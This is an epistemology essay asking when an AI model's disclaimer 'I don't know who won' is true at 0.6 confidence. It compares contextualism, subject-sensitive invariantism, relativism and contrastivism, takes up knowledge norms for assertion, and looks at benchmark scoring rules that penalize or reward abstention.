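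If a model has no stakes, every outcome is equally good for it. Assuming that Sugeno won cannot change which acts are best for it, so the model cannot fail the test. If 0.6 is otherwise enough for knowledge, the disclaimer is false in front of the engraver as well as at the quiz. For such a model, subject-sensitive invariantism gives the same verdicts as classical invariantism. It also makes indifference an advantage, because a model that aims to keep errors off plaques would fail to know what an indifferent model knows at the same confidence. Learning that the indifferent model knows who won would be of little use to the engraver, since this knowledge would make it rational for the model, but not for her, to act on the name.

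More plausibly, a model takes on the stakes of the person it is helping. It is not easier for a doctor to know that a drug is safe just because someone else will take it. On this version, the model can know something in the quiz player's chat and fail to know it in the engraver's, at the same moment and with the same parameters. That is tolerable if we treat the model in each conversation as a separate subject. But if the engraver never mentions the plaque, the two chats could be identical word for word. If her actual stakes count, the disclaimer would still be true in her chat and false in the quiz player's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on some versions the subject's beliefs about the stakes matter instead. The model then has no reason to treat the two users differently, but it may know something only because the engraver didn't mention the plaque.

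Past-tense claims are a problem for this view whichever stakes we choose. "The model knew who won until she mentioned the plaque" sounds wrong, yet the view allows that it could be true. Hawthorne replies that people project their present worries onto other times. MacFarlane answers that projection could then also explain why people call their own earlier knowledge claims false, and those judgements are among the best evidence for preferring subject-sensitive invariantism to contextualism. According to *Pragmatics without Pragmatism*, a reply to Fantl and McGrath, many people also find it extremely implausible that stakes affect whether one is in a position to know.

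### A chat log with two readers

MacFarlane's own theory, relativism, starts from the way people take back claims to know things. A man at work says he knows that his car is in his driveway. Somebody asks how he knows that no one has stolen it, and he admits that he doesn't. He will then deny that he knows where his car is, or that he knew two minutes ago, and will call his earlier claim false. His change of mind is a problem for a fixed standard, his denial that he knew earlier for the view that the subject's situation at the time sets the standard, and his calling the earlier claim false for contextualism.

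Relativists explain all of this by letting the person who assesses a knowledge claim set its standard. MacFarlane (2009) summarizes the view in *Relativism and Knowledge Attributions*, writing that "know" expresses the same relation in every conversation and that the context that matters is the one from which someone judges the claim.

Suppose the quiz player reads the model's disclaimer during the quiz, applies a standard of 0.5, and calls it false. A month later an auditor reads the log for the publisher of a reference book, applies a standard of 0.95, and calls it true. A contextualist would tell the auditor to judge the sentence by the standard of the quiz and mark it false. A relativist would tell her to use her own standard. On the relativist's view, the quiz player and the auditor disagree about a single claim, yet neither has made a mistake. If the quiz player later takes over the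 auditor's job and reopens the log, the relativist would say she should withdraw her old verdict.

This fits how people respond when someone challenges their knowledge claims. MacFarlane imagines a witness who swears that he knew where his car was and then admits that he couldn't rule out theft. The judge reminds him of his oath. The witness could explain that his first answer was true by an easier standard, but MacFarlane expects him to concede that it was false, even at the risk of a perjury charge.

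Disclaimers, unlike knowledge claims, become vulnerable when the standard falls rather than when it rises. It is much less clear that people withdraw a disclaimer because the standard has fallen. In Blome-Tillmann's party case, Hannah's claim that she hadn't known the bank would be open sounds true, though by the party's relaxed standard it should sound false. A relativist could reply that talking about the bank brings back the old standard, but then the same might happen whenever anyone reopens a log.

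The closed log raises a further problem. MacFarlane explains what it means for a claim to be true for one assessor and false for another by appealing to the speaker's duties. Someone who asserts something must defend it against challenges, by the standard in force when the challenge comes, or withdraw it. A model can do this while the chat is open, but it can't answer an auditor who reads the log after the chat has ended. She could show the log to a new session of the same model, but it is unclear whether a new session inherits the old one's commitments. MacFarlane says that people may come to treat a speaker who keeps failing to answer challenges as a measuring instrument. An auditor might well treat the log this way, and ask how often the model is wrong after such a reply instead of whether the reply was true.

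### Sugeno rather than Pauling

Contrastivists attribute the variation to the alternatives. Jonathan Schaffer argues in *Knowing the Answer* that all knowledge, not only knowledge of who or where, depends on a question. On his view, knowledge relates a subject, a true proposition and a question, which amounts to knowing that one thing is the case rather than the alternatives.

Schaffer's main example is George W. Bush speaking on television. Almost anyone can tell whether it is Bush or the singer Janet Jackson, but it is much harder to tell whether it is Bush or Will Ferrell, a comedian who impersonates him. If knowing the answer only required knowing that Bush is on television, everyone who could answer one question could answer the other. Schaffer finds the same pattern with "forget". A man who left his keys on the table can forget whether he left them there or by the phone, without forgetting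 whether he left them there or in the fridge.

Now suppose a user asks the model to choose between Michio Sugeno and the chemist Linus Pauling. The model gives Sugeno 0.6, Tanaka 0.2 and Pauling 0.001. We can work out how strongly it favours Sugeno over each rival by ignoring all the other names:

| Question | Share of the probability on Sugeno |
|---|---|
| Was it Sugeno or Pauling? | 0.6 / 0.601 ≈ 0.998 |
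| Was it Sugeno or Tanaka? | 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 |
| Who was it? | 0.6 |

If knowing requires 0.95, the model knows that the winner was Sugeno rather than Pauling, but not that it was Sugeno rather than Tanaka. (Schaffer writes of eliminating alternatives, and the figures are only one way of making that precise.) According to Schaffer, an open "who" question takes its alternatives from the context, from the possibilities that the speakers treat as live. Tanaka will usually be among them, so "I don't know" is a true reply to "Who received the award?", though it would be a false reply to "Was it Sugeno or Pauling?" Getting the model to answer "Sugeno" by offering Pauling as the alternative therefore does not show that its earlier disclaimer was false.

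Hawthorne has a simpler explanation of such cases. A question can be evidence, because someone who hears "Bush or Jackson?" may infer that it is one of the two. Schaffer replies that we can ask whether people know the answer to a question they have never heard, or one whose options they don't trust. For a model that has read the list, Hawthorne's explanation seems at least as good. The model learns from the list that one of the two men won, and its confidence in Sugeno rises from 0.6 to 0.998. An invariantist can say that the model didn't know before it saw the list and does now. The theories have different implications if the experimenter keeps the list to herself and asks a colleague, "Does it know whether it was Sugeno or Pauling?" Schaffer would answer yes. But the model may know only that it wasn't Pauling, and the colleague, not the model, can work out the rest.

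Other philosophers think that ordinary knowledge of a proposition can replace Schaffer's three-part relation. *Knowledge-wh and the problem of convergent knowledge* replies that a question can have more than one true answer, so people who know different answers to it needn't know the same proposition. Michael Cohen (2021), not the Cohen of the airport case, shows that the three-part relation reduces to the ordinary two-part one within one formal logic of questions. By contrast, Glanzberg (2018), in *Sources of Context-Dependence*, builds on Schaffer's work to defend a version of the view that knowledge claims are sensitive to questions.

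For disclaimers, the main difficulty is that a list of alternatives doesn't determine how firmly the model must exclude them. At 0.6 against 0.2, a quiz player might say that the model has more or less excluded Tanaka, while an engraver would say that it hasn't. If the two users ask the same question with the same live options, contrastivists have to give them the same verdict or bring back a movable threshold.

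### The verdicts side by side

The table assumes that the model believes Sugeno won, has 0.6 confidence in this by every measure, cannot search, and replies "I don't know" to the open question. The standard is 0.5 for the quiz, about 0.67 for the examination that deducts two marks for an error, and 0.95 for the plaque. We also assume that knowledge never requires less than 0.5, which favors the idea that a model at 0.6 can know anything.

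| Theory | Casual quiz | Examination | Engraved plaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextualism, with a simple threshold | False: 0.6 is above 0.5 | True: 0.6 is below 0.67 | True: 0.6 is below 0.95 |
| Classical invariantism, standard fixed at 0.5 | False: 0.6 is enough everywhere | False: the penalty is a reason for silence only | False: the engraver should check, but the model knows |
| Classical invariantism, standard fixed at 0.95 | True: 0.6 is never enough | True: same reason | True: same reason |
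| Subject-sensitive invariantism, model without stakes | False: 0.6 is enough and errors cost the model nothing | False: lost marks mean nothing to it | False: the cost falls on the engraver |
| Subject-sensitive invariantism, model with its user's stakes | False: naming Sugeno is rational | True: silence is better | True: silence is much better |
| Relativism | Undetermined until someone assesses it: false for the players, true for the auditor | Undetermined: true for the examiner, false for a quiz player who reads the script | Undetermined: true for the engraver, false for a quiz player who reads the log |
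| Contrastivism | Undetermined: nothing fixes which rivals are live | True: the syllabus makes Tanaka a live option, and 0.2 is too much to exclude | True: any wrong name would ruin the plaque, so Tanaka is live |

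## Whether moderate confidence can amount to knowledge

The model's disclaimer is false only if some ordinary standard for "know" is low enough for a confidence of 0.6 to meet it. The comparison of theories relied on the assumption that one is. If none is, the disclaimer is true in every conversation, however much θ varies between them. The thought experiments support opposite answers. Some describe people who seem to know things they are very unsure of, while others describe people who are nearly certain of a truth and still don't seem to know it.

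### The unconfident examinee

In Colin Radford's 1966 example, Jean insists that he knows no English history. When a friend quizzes him, he feels as if he is guessing, but he gets five of ten questions right, including the year Queen Elizabeth died. He concludes that he must have known some English history after all. Radford agrees, and holds that Jean knew the queen died in 1603 without believing it.

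If Radford is right, Jean's sincere disclaimer was false, and a model's lack of belief in an answer would not be enough to make its disclaimer true. David Armstrong replied that the case was too unclear to test a theory of knowledge, and the debate largely stopped until Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, asked passers-by on a university campus about a similar story. Kate has studied hard for a history exam, and a few hours earlier she recited to a friend the date that the last question asks for. When she reaches that question, the teacher announces that one minute is left. Kate panics, can't recall the date, and writes "1603" as a guess. Each person answered one question about her, and thirty people answered each version. Of those asked whether Kate knew the date, 87% said yes, compared with 37% of those asked whether she believed it. When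 the question used "think" instead of "believe", 77% said yes, perhaps because some people took it to mean something like "guess".

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel explain this with Gilbert Ryle's idea that knowing is a capacity to get something right, while believing is a tendency. They compare Kate to someone who can juggle six balls even though most attempts fail. By that analogy, a model could know who won the award even if it usually gave another name, and a confidence of 0.6 would be more than enough. The analogy needs some limit, because a program that printed the name of every engineer in Japan could also produce Sugeno's. Kate's answer therefore has to come from the right kind of trace of her earlier learning.

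Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, accept that Kate knows the date but argue that she believes it too. They say the information is stored in her mind and guides her "guess", and panic masks it as careful packaging masks the fragility of a glass. When they repeated the surveys with wording that brought out this sense of "believe", people's answers fit the view that knowledge requires belief. But Murray, Sytsma and Livengood (2012), in *God Knows (But does God Believe?)*, report four more studies and conclude that philosophers shouldn't treat that view as the default.

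Whoever is right about belief, Kate is a poor match for the model in the running example. Once her panic passes, she will presumably recall the date with confidence. The model has no higher confidence to recover, since it is at 0.6 by every measure. Kate is more like a model that would give Sugeno 0.97 if a badly worded instruction were not making it hesitate. Jean seems closer because half his answers are wrong, but his score tells us little about how well he remembers 1603. Getting half right is far better than chance for historical dates, and he may remember that date well and have no memory of the ones he got wrong.

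### Thinking that Sugeno won

Another way to defend moderate confidence is to lower the requirements for belief. Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre argue in *Belief is weak* (2016) that believing something only requires thinking it likely, whereas asserting it requires something closer to complete confidence. Holguín's *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing* (2022) sets an even lower requirement. Suppose a woman holds 48 of the 100 tickets in a lottery and 52 other people hold one each. If someone asks who you think will win, you can reasonably name her, although she will probably lose. With more tickets and more entrants, the favourite's chance can be as small as we like. Holguín concludes that to think something is to guess that it answers the question at hand, and he suspects that the same is true of believing.

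On this view, whether it is reasonable to think something depends on how probable the alternatives are, as well as on how probable it is. If three horses have chances of 40%, 35% and 25%, it is reasonable to think that the first will win. If the first horse's chance rises to 45% but the second's rises to 50%, it is no longer reasonable to think so. What it is reasonable to think also depends on how the question divides up the possibilities. If there is a 40% chance that James Bond is in London and a 20% chance that he is in each of three German cities, the best guess at his city is London, but the best guess at his country is Germany.

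Neither reversal can happen at 0.6. No rival can have more than 0.4, and however we group the names, the group that includes Sugeno has at least 0.6. The best guess is therefore "Sugeno" when the user asks who won and "yes" when she asks whether Sugeno won. Below 0.5, this is no longer guaranteed. A model that gives Sugeno 0.35 might guess "Sugeno" in reply to "Who won?" and "no" in reply to "Did Sugeno win?"

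A confidence of 0.6 still doesn't settle whether the model thinks that Sugeno won. Holguín allows people with the same odds to stay agnostic, or to say only that one of the two most likely candidates will win. On our functional definition of belief, it depends on what the model does with the name. If the model uses Sugeno's name when asked for a list of Japanese prizewinners or a caption for a photograph of the 2010 winner, it believes that he won. If it gives the name only when forced to answer and relies on no name in other tasks, the name is a guess. If an experimenter can read the name off the model's activations but the name affects nothing the model writes, it is neither a belief nor a guess.

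Some philosophers reject the view that belief is weak. In *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, Clarke finds other English expressions for attributing belief that fail the tests that Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre use to argue that belief is weak. *A Puzzle About Weak Belief* argues that the view has trouble with beliefs of the form "if A, then B".

But even if weak belief is correct, it gives little support to the idea that a confidence of 0.6 is enough for knowledge. Much of the evidence for weak belief comes from remarks like "I think it will rain, but I don't know that it will", which rely on a difference between thinking and knowing. Holguín himself notes that "I don't know" is a perfectly good answer to "Who will win the lottery?" even when one person holds 99 of the 100 tickets.

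### Knowledge as true belief

Crispin Sartwell denies that there is any such gap. In the early 1990s he argued that knowledge is merely true belief, without any requirement of evidence or reliability. If we combine this with weak belief, the disclaimer is false at 0.6 and at much lower levels. But then anyone who thinks the woman with 48 tickets will win knows that she will, if she does, which is very hard to accept. Sartwell avoids this result by setting a stricter standard for belief. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Defining Knowledge* that he doesn't count a guess as a belief, because a belief has to cohere with a person's other beliefs.

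Alvin Goldman and Erik Olsson claim, more modestly, that "know" has a weak sense, in which it means true belief, as well as a stronger one. If someone asks how many people in a room know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, we count the people who have the information and don't ask where they got it. Similarly, "Three teams knew that one" at a quiz seems to mean little more than that three teams wrote down the right answer. This weak sense might explain the low standard in the pub quiz, though having two senses is different from having a standard that changes with the conversation.

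The weak sense is harder to find when people talk about themselves. "I think it was Sugeno, but I don't know" is an ordinary remark. If "know" meant true belief here, the speaker would in effect be saying "I think it was Sugeno, but it wasn't", and nobody hears the remark that way. The weak sense suits someone who already has the answer and is checking who else has it. A speaker who disclaims knowledge isn't in that position, but the user who looks up the award and says "So you did know" is. Her remark may be true in the weak sense even though the model's disclaimer was true in the stronger one.

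### Lotteries, lucky truths and safety

Suppose you hold one of the million tickets in a lottery. The organisers have drawn the winner but not announced it, and your ticket has lost. You can be 99.9999% confident that it has lost, yet most philosophers would say you don't know this until you see the result. But someone who reads yesterday's football score in a newspaper does know the score, although newspapers presumably misprint scores more often than once in a million. No confidence threshold θ gives both verdicts, because the more confident person is the one who lacks knowledge.

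The contextualist Stewart Cohen suggests that thinking about a lottery makes the chance of error stand out in a way that reading a newspaper does not. But on this explanation, the ticket-holder needs a reason to rule out one particular error, and θ is a poor substitute for such a reason.

A belief held for excellent reasons can also fail to be knowledge because it is true only by luck. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, describes a man named Smith who has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Smith infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, a city he has picked at random. Jones doesn't own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and he has good reason for it, but he doesn't know it. He wouldn't have known it even if he had been certain, and one of the definitions of knowledge that Gettier rejects is A. J. Ayer's, which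 requires the subject to be sure.

A model could be lucky in the same way. Suppose it reads a web page that lists every winner of the award one year late, except that a second mistake has put Sugeno back under 2010, the correct year. The model then has a sensible reason to give his name a probability of 0.99, and the name is right. But if it replied "I don't know", it would seem to be telling the truth.

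A model's confidence may not reflect this kind of luck. In one experiment in *From Evidence to Belief*, two older OpenAI models received mathematics problems with explanations that reached the right answer by wrong steps. GPT-3.5's mean stated confidence was 0.998 with sound explanations and 0.988 with these flawed ones. GPT-4o's fell further, from 0.991 to 0.830, but it also got many more answers wrong, so it may have been reacting to its own confusion rather than to the quality of the reasoning.

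Many philosophers, among them Ernest Sosa and Timothy Williamson, think that knowledge requires a belief to be safe, meaning roughly that it could not easily have been false. The lottery ticket could easily have won, and the web page could easily have carried only one of its two mistakes. (DeRose's sensitivity is a different test.)

Whether the model's answer is safe at 0.6 depends on how widely we look for errors. If the model chooses its words with some randomness, it would have given a wrong name in about four runs out of ten, so its answer is hardly safe. If it always writes the most probable name, it will answer "Sugeno" every time, and the answer looks safer. But by stipulation, about 40% of the model's answers with 0.6 confidence in the running example are wrong. If they all come from the same process, that process often leads to error, and the disclaimer is true at the quiz as well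 as at the engraver's. But the answers may come from different processes, and the source matters here as it does for sensitivity. A name from a trace of the awards list might be safe, while a name from a loose association might be unsafe at the same confidence.

So confidence above θ is at most necessary for knowledge. Confidence below θ makes the disclaimer true, but confidence above θ doesn't by itself make it false, because the answer must also come from the right kind of source. The disclaimer is therefore not automatically false at the pub quiz, even though the confidence of 0.6 exceeds the threshold of 0.5. If Radford is right about Jean, a speaker can know the answer even when the confidence they feel or would report is below θ, though θ might still be a minimum for how firmly they have stored the answer.

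### One rival or forty

If the model assigns Sugeno a probability of 0.6, the remaining 0.4 might all go to Tanaka, or it might be spread over forty engineers at 0.01 each. The chance of error is the same, but some accounts of knowledge treat the two cases differently.

| Test | 0.4 on Tanaka | 0.01 on each of forty names |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in Sugeno | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Best guess at who won | Sugeno | Sugeno |
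| Share for Sugeno against his strongest rival alone | 0.6 / 1 = 0.60 | 0.6 / 0.61 ≈ 0.98 |
| Lewis's Rule of Belief | Tanaka's 0.4 rules out knowledge | no rival is likely enough to rule it out |

The last row depends on an exception to the rule, which lets us ignore a possibility whose probability is high only because it is unspecific. "Somebody else won" has a probability of 0.4 in both cases, but in the forty-name case this is only because it covers forty people. If we may ignore the possibility that each of them won, the model can know that Sugeno won despite a 40% chance of being wrong. Lewis might avoid this result with his Rule of Resemblance, under which we also may not ignore a possibility that saliently resembles what actually happened. He uses this rule to explain why people don't know that their lottery tickets have lost. It is unclear whether another engineer's victory resembles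 Sugeno's as closely as one winning ticket resembles another.

Our reactions to the forty-name case may also be unreliable. In *The Alternative-Outcomes Effect*, Windschitl and Wells (1998) asked people to imagine holding 21 of the 88 tickets in a raffle, a 23.9% chance of winning. People rated their chances on a verbal scale from 0 ("impossible") to 10 ("certain"). The average rating was 6.1 when the five other guests held 12 to 15 tickets each, but 5.3 when one guest held 52. Other participants, who answered in percentages, gave much the same estimates in both versions. In *The Dud-Alternative Effect in Likelihood Judgment*, Windschitl found that adding implausible rivals often makes the favourite seem more likely, including when the uncertainty is about a trivia fact. Sugeno may therefore seem more likely when the alternatives are forty obscure names than when the alternative is Tanaka,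 and we may be more inclined to say that the model knows.

How the remaining 0.4 is spread can affect what the model believes and how stable that belief is. Fierro and colleagues define a model's belief as an answer it holds with high confidence relative to the alternatives, and Sugeno stands out more clearly when the 0.4 is divided among many rivals. A small change in the question's wording might also switch the model's answer from Sugeno to Tanaka if Tanaka has the whole 0.4, whereas a rival at 0.01 is not close to overtaking Sugeno. But in both cases, the engraver has a 40% chance of ruining the plaque if she cuts Sugeno's name.

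### Ignorance and not knowing

If a model has the right name but too little confidence in it to know it, the model falls awkwardly between knowledge and ignorance. Rik Peels argues that being ignorant of a truth means lacking a true belief in it, while Pierre Le Morvan defends the traditional view that it means lacking knowledge of it. They would disagree about a traveller who reads the right time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. He doesn't know the time, but he has a true belief about it, so Peels would say he isn't ignorant of it.

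Our judgements about excuses tend to favour Peels. Someone who has a hunch that a cake contains nuts, and is right, can hardly plead ignorance after serving it to a guest with an allergy. In Le Morvan's favour, "he doesn't know the time, but he isn't ignorant of it" sounds strained, as if the speaker were contradicting herself. Goldman and Olsson use this apparent opposition between knowledge and ignorance to argue for their weak sense of "know". They reason that someone with a true belief isn't ignorant, and that someone who isn't ignorant of a thing must in some sense know it. Peels can agree that the traveller isn't ignorant of the time without agreeing that he knows it.

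Suppose, then, that the model believes Sugeno won, but that a confidence of 0.6 is too weak for knowledge. "I don't know who won" is true. "I am ignorant of who won" is also true if ignorance is lack of knowledge, as Le Morvan holds, but false if it is lack of true belief, as Peels holds. On Le Morvan's view, contextualists should expect the standard for "ignorant" to change with the standard for "know" from one conversation to another. On Peels's view, the engraver can raise the standard for "know" as high as she likes without making the model any more ignorant.

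Few people would say "I am ignorant of who won", and a chatbot is more likely to write "I have no idea". That phrase denies having even a guess, so it is false if the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to Sugeno having won, whether or not moderate confidence can amount to knowledge.

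## Confidence thresholds for asserting and for disclaiming

Thought experiments about knowledge don't settle whether a model with 0.6 confidence can know who won. We can instead ask when the model should give the name. If a speaker should say "Sugeno won" only when she knows that he did, then we may be able to infer how much confidence a model needs before "I don't know" becomes false from how much it needs before it answers. This works only if answering and knowing have the same standard, which philosophers dispute.

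### The knowledge rule and its rivals

Timothy Williamson's rule is that one must assert something only if one knows it. He thinks the rule is part of what assertion is, much as the rules of chess are part of chess. Someone who breaks it still makes an assertion, but a defective one, even if she reasonably thought she knew and is not to blame.

The rule that a speaker may assert only what she knows explains why "Sugeno won, but I don't know that he did" sounds contradictory, although both parts could be true. If she knows that Sugeno won, as the rule requires, the rest of her sentence is false. *The Knowledge Account of Assertion and Moore's Paradox about Knowledge* attributes roughly this explanation to both Williamson and DeRose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another route to the rule, through Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which tell speakers to try to say what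 is true and not to say what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. Someone who succeeds in all this has a true belief backed by evidence, which is close to the usual conditions for knowledge.

Matt Weiner thinks the rule is too strong. He requires only that an assertion be true, and leaves the rest to conversational norms that apply to everything we say. Whiting, in *Truth is (Still) the Norm for Assertion*, also defends a truth rule, under which one may assert something if and only if it is true. Jennifer Lackey and Igor Douven don't require truth. Lackey requires that it be reasonable for the speaker to believe what she says, and Douven requires that what the speaker says be rationally credible to her.

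The truth rule allows the model to answer "Sugeno" flatly at 0.6 confidence because Sugeno did win, though the model can't be sure that it is complying. Lackey and Douven would ask whether 0.6 makes the answer reasonable to believe, and they would give the same verdict if Tanaka had won. Williamson's rule allows the answer only if 0.6 is enough for knowledge, which is what we wanted to find out. But if one of the weaker rules is correct, a model can properly answer "Sugeno" without knowing that he won, so we can't use the threshold for answering to determine when a disclaimer is false.

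### DeRose's argument from assertion

DeRose uses the knowledge rule to argue for contextualism:

1. To assert something properly, a speaker must be in a strong enough epistemic position.
2. The knowledge rule is the only rule about how strong that position must be, so a speaker's position is strong enough if and only if she knows.
3. In any conversation, then, the standard for properly asserting "Sugeno won" is the standard for truly saying "I know that Sugeno won".
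4. The standard for proper assertion varies from one conversation to another.
5. So the standard for "I know" varies too.

Suppose someone with the model's evidence can say "Sugeno" outright at the quiz but has to tell the engraver "I think it was Sugeno". If the standard for asserting has risen from 0.5 to 0.95, then by DeRose's argument the standard for "know" has risen with it, and the disclaimer of knowledge is false at the quiz and true in front of the engraver. Montminy and Skolits point out that DeRose and Cohen both state the knowledge rule as a rule about the word "know". Under that rule, the speaker has to meet whatever standard the word has in her own conversation.

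Williamson's rule makes knowledge necessary for asserting, but DeRose's second step also requires it to be sufficient. Disclaimers depend on the sufficiency, because we can infer "the model doesn't know that Sugeno won" from "the model shouldn't tell the engraver that he won" only if a model that knew would be allowed to tell her. Leite (2007), in *How to Link Assertion and Knowledge Without Going Contextualist*, observes that DeRose does not explicitly defend this assumption. Someone who thinks that a plaque calls for more than knowledge can accept Williamson's rule, advise the model to withhold the name, and still call its disclaimer false.

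### Breaking the link between asserting and knowing

Leite's main charge is that DeRose uses "warranted assertion" in two senses. In the first sense, an assertion is warranted if nobody in the conversation could fairly object, "But you don't know that". Whether an assertion is warranted in this sense varies between conversations. In the second sense, an assertion is warranted if it complies with the knowledge rule, and only this sense connects assertion with the truth of "I know".

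In Leite's example, a man is having drinks with friends during the 2004 American presidential election when someone asks who is going to win, and he says "Kerry". Nobody there thinks he knows this or would object that he doesn't. If his six-year-old son sincerely wants to know who will win, the man should say "I don't know, but I think that Kerry will", although his evidence is the same. Leite argues that the knowledge rule applies in both conversations, but the friends don't care whether the man follows it. Similarly, a father who lets his son take back bad moves is still playing chess with him, although they are playing it incorrectly, for good reasons.

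The example is awkward for DeRose because it suggests that people can assert something without knowing it even in an easy conversation, where his argument predicts that the standard for "know" has dropped. If quiz players are like the friends, they can accept "Sugeno" from a model at 0.6 confidence without thinking that it knows the answer, and its disclaimer could be true even in a quiz. But Kerry's victory was a prediction, and people may be less willing to say that anyone knows the future than that someone knows about a prize awarded in 2010.

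Turri, in *Epistemic Invariantism and Speech Act Contextualism*, argues that the standard for assertion stays fixed, while the kind of speech act a sentence performs varies with context. "You will not speak in class today" can be a prediction or an order, depending on which one someone has asked for. Turri ranks the speech acts that aim at truth by how much of the speaker's credibility they put at risk. From lowest to highest, they are guesses, conjectures, assertions, and then oaths and guarantees. The more credibility a speaker risks, the stronger her epistemic position has to be. Assertion requires knowledge, and a guarantee may require knowing that one knows.

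In Turri's example, a man is walking with his family to a mailbox within sight of their front door. When his wife asks if the door is locked, he says that it is, and he repeats this when she suggests he might be mistaken. In another version, they are driving off for a week's holiday after a series of burglaries nearby, and she points out that the bolt sometimes clicks without locking. This time he says only, "I think it's locked, but I'd better go back and check." DeRose would say that he no longer meets the standard for "know". On Turri's account, he still knows that the door is locked, but after what his wife has said, repeating "It's locked" would be a guarantee, and he isn't in a position to give one.

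If the engraver is likewise asking for a guarantee, the model is right not to tell her "Sugeno", whether or not it knows that he won. This explains why it should withhold the name, but not why it should say "I don't know". The man in the car never says that he doesn't know whether the door is locked. DeRose asks invariantists why a speaker who knows something may say "I don't know" when the stakes are high, rather than just avoid saying "I know", since on their view "I don't know" is false. Leite calls this question extremely important, and is himself inclined to deny that the standards for properly saying who knows what vary. *Assertion, Knowledge, and Invariant Standards* argues that claims to know merely seem false in such cases, because they convey something false. That explains why speakers avoid "I know", but MacFarlane's objection about misleading truths still applies to saying "I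 don't know".

Thomas Blackson grants all of DeRose's premises but objects that they show only that the standard for "I know" varies. Since the speaker is also the subject, the variation could come from the subject's situation, as subject-sensitive invariantists believe. For disclaimers, this affects why they are true or false more than whether they are true, at least if the model takes on the engraver's stakes.

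### When answering pays

People who test language models can set a standard for answering directly, by choosing how to score the replies. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose telling the model the scoring along with the question. They pick a threshold *t*, award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for declining, and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) for an error. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right can then expect

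*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

points from answering. Since 1 − *t* is positive, this is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A model that wants the highest expected score should therefore answer when its confidence exceeds *t* and decline when its confidence is lower. At 0.6, the results are:

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for an error | Expected score for answering at 0.6 | Better choice |
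|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 | answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | decline |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 − 3.6 = −3.0 | decline |

A scoring rule can create the same incentives without penalties by awarding 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an error, and *t* for declining. Answering with 0.6 confidence then has an expected score of 0.6 at either threshold. Declining scores 0.5 at the lower threshold and 0.75 at the higher one, so the model should again answer in the first case and decline in the second. Kalai and colleagues use this version in their main experiment because they find its incentives easier to understand.

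Conversely, a penalty of *L* gives a threshold of *L*/(1 + *L*), so the examination's penalty of 2 gives about 0.67 and the plaque's penalty of 19 gives 0.95. Ordinary tests of models deduct nothing for a wrong answer, so their threshold is 0 and a model can't raise its score by declining to answer. *Why language models hallucinate* (Kalai et al., OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a model asked for somebody's birthday. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, whereas "I don't know" earns nothing. Only one of the ten prominent benchmarks examined in the paper gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

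The derivation relies only on the chance that the answer is right. The score doesn't depend on whether the model has good evidence or whether its answer could easily have been false. In the million-ticket lottery, a model should answer "The ticket has lost" at any threshold below 0.999999, even if it doesn't know this. The scoring rule therefore differs from the knowledge rule, and a model can follow one while breaking the other.

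### Whether a stated threshold changes what "know" means

Suppose the user writes, "Answer only if you are more than 75% confident. Otherwise say 'I don't know'." An obedient model at 0.6 will disclaim. (Whether real models obey such instructions is a matter for experiments.)

On DeRose's view, the user's threshold for asserting seems to set the standard for "know" as well. Her threshold can be part of the conversation's shared standard because she states it openly, unlike an operator's hidden instruction. If 75% is the standard for both, the disclaimer is true. If she had written 50%, the same disclaimer would be false, provided that the model's answer also came from the right kind of source. A model that obeyed the threshold would then never make a false disclaimer, because it would disclaim only when its confidence was too low for knowledge.

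The view that the standard for "know" moves with the confidence threshold becomes implausible at low thresholds. One instruction that Kalai and colleagues suggest is to make a best guess if unsure, which amounts to a threshold of 0. If the standard for "know" fell to 0 as well, a model that gave Sugeno a probability of 0.05, and everyone else less, could know that he won. DeRose can reply that a best guess is not an assertion, so the knowledge rule doesn't apply to it. That seems right, but it means that a prompt can set a threshold for answering without changing the standard for "know", and DeRose would have to explain which thresholds change that standard too. Turri has less trouble, because he can treat "Sugeno" as a guess at a threshold of 0 and as something close to a guarantee at 0.95, while knowing requires the same thing at every threshold.

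Leite could say that the user's statement of how careful she wants the model to be doesn't affect what knowledge requires. If knowledge always requires a confidence of 0.5, the model's disclaimer is false, even though the model did what she asked. If knowledge always requires 0.95, the disclaimer is true, but a model at 0.8 will give her a name that it doesn't know to be right. Some relativists could also separate the standard for assertion from the standard for knowledge. *Truth-Relativism, Norm-Relativism and Assertion* describes two options for them, and on the one it considers arguably more plausible, which norm of assertion is in force is a relative matter. A stated threshold might then change the norm without changing the standard for "know". Subject-sensitive invariantists are closer to DeRose, because a penalty for errors gives the model something to lose, if its score matters to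 it.

A follow-up question tends to favour DeRose's critics. Suppose a user's threshold is 50%, the model answers "Sugeno", and she asks, "Do you know that?" The reply "No, I'm only about 60% sure" sounds natural, though it would be false if her threshold had fixed the meaning of "know". DeRose could say that her question raised the standard, but the user may only have wanted to hear how sure the model was. A user who wants her threshold to fix the meaning of "know" can stipulate it: "Count yourself as knowing an answer if you are more than 75% confident in it." Even an invariantist can accept that "know" then has a special meaning in that chat.

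### Withholding an answer and denying knowledge

For scoring purposes, "I don't know" is one of several ways to decline. OpenAI describes the whole category as replies that give no specific answer, and in one procedure that Kalai and colleagues tested, "I don't know" is just the output whenever two of a model's answers disagree. But the replies in this category make different claims, and some make none:

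| Reply | Does it give the name? | When it is false |
|---|---|---|
| "Pass" | no | never |
| "I'm not confident enough to answer" | no | if the model's confidence is above the threshold for answering |
| "I don't know" | no | if the model knows that Sugeno won |
| "I'm about 60% sure it was Sugeno" | yes, with a warning | if the model's confidence is not about 0.6 |
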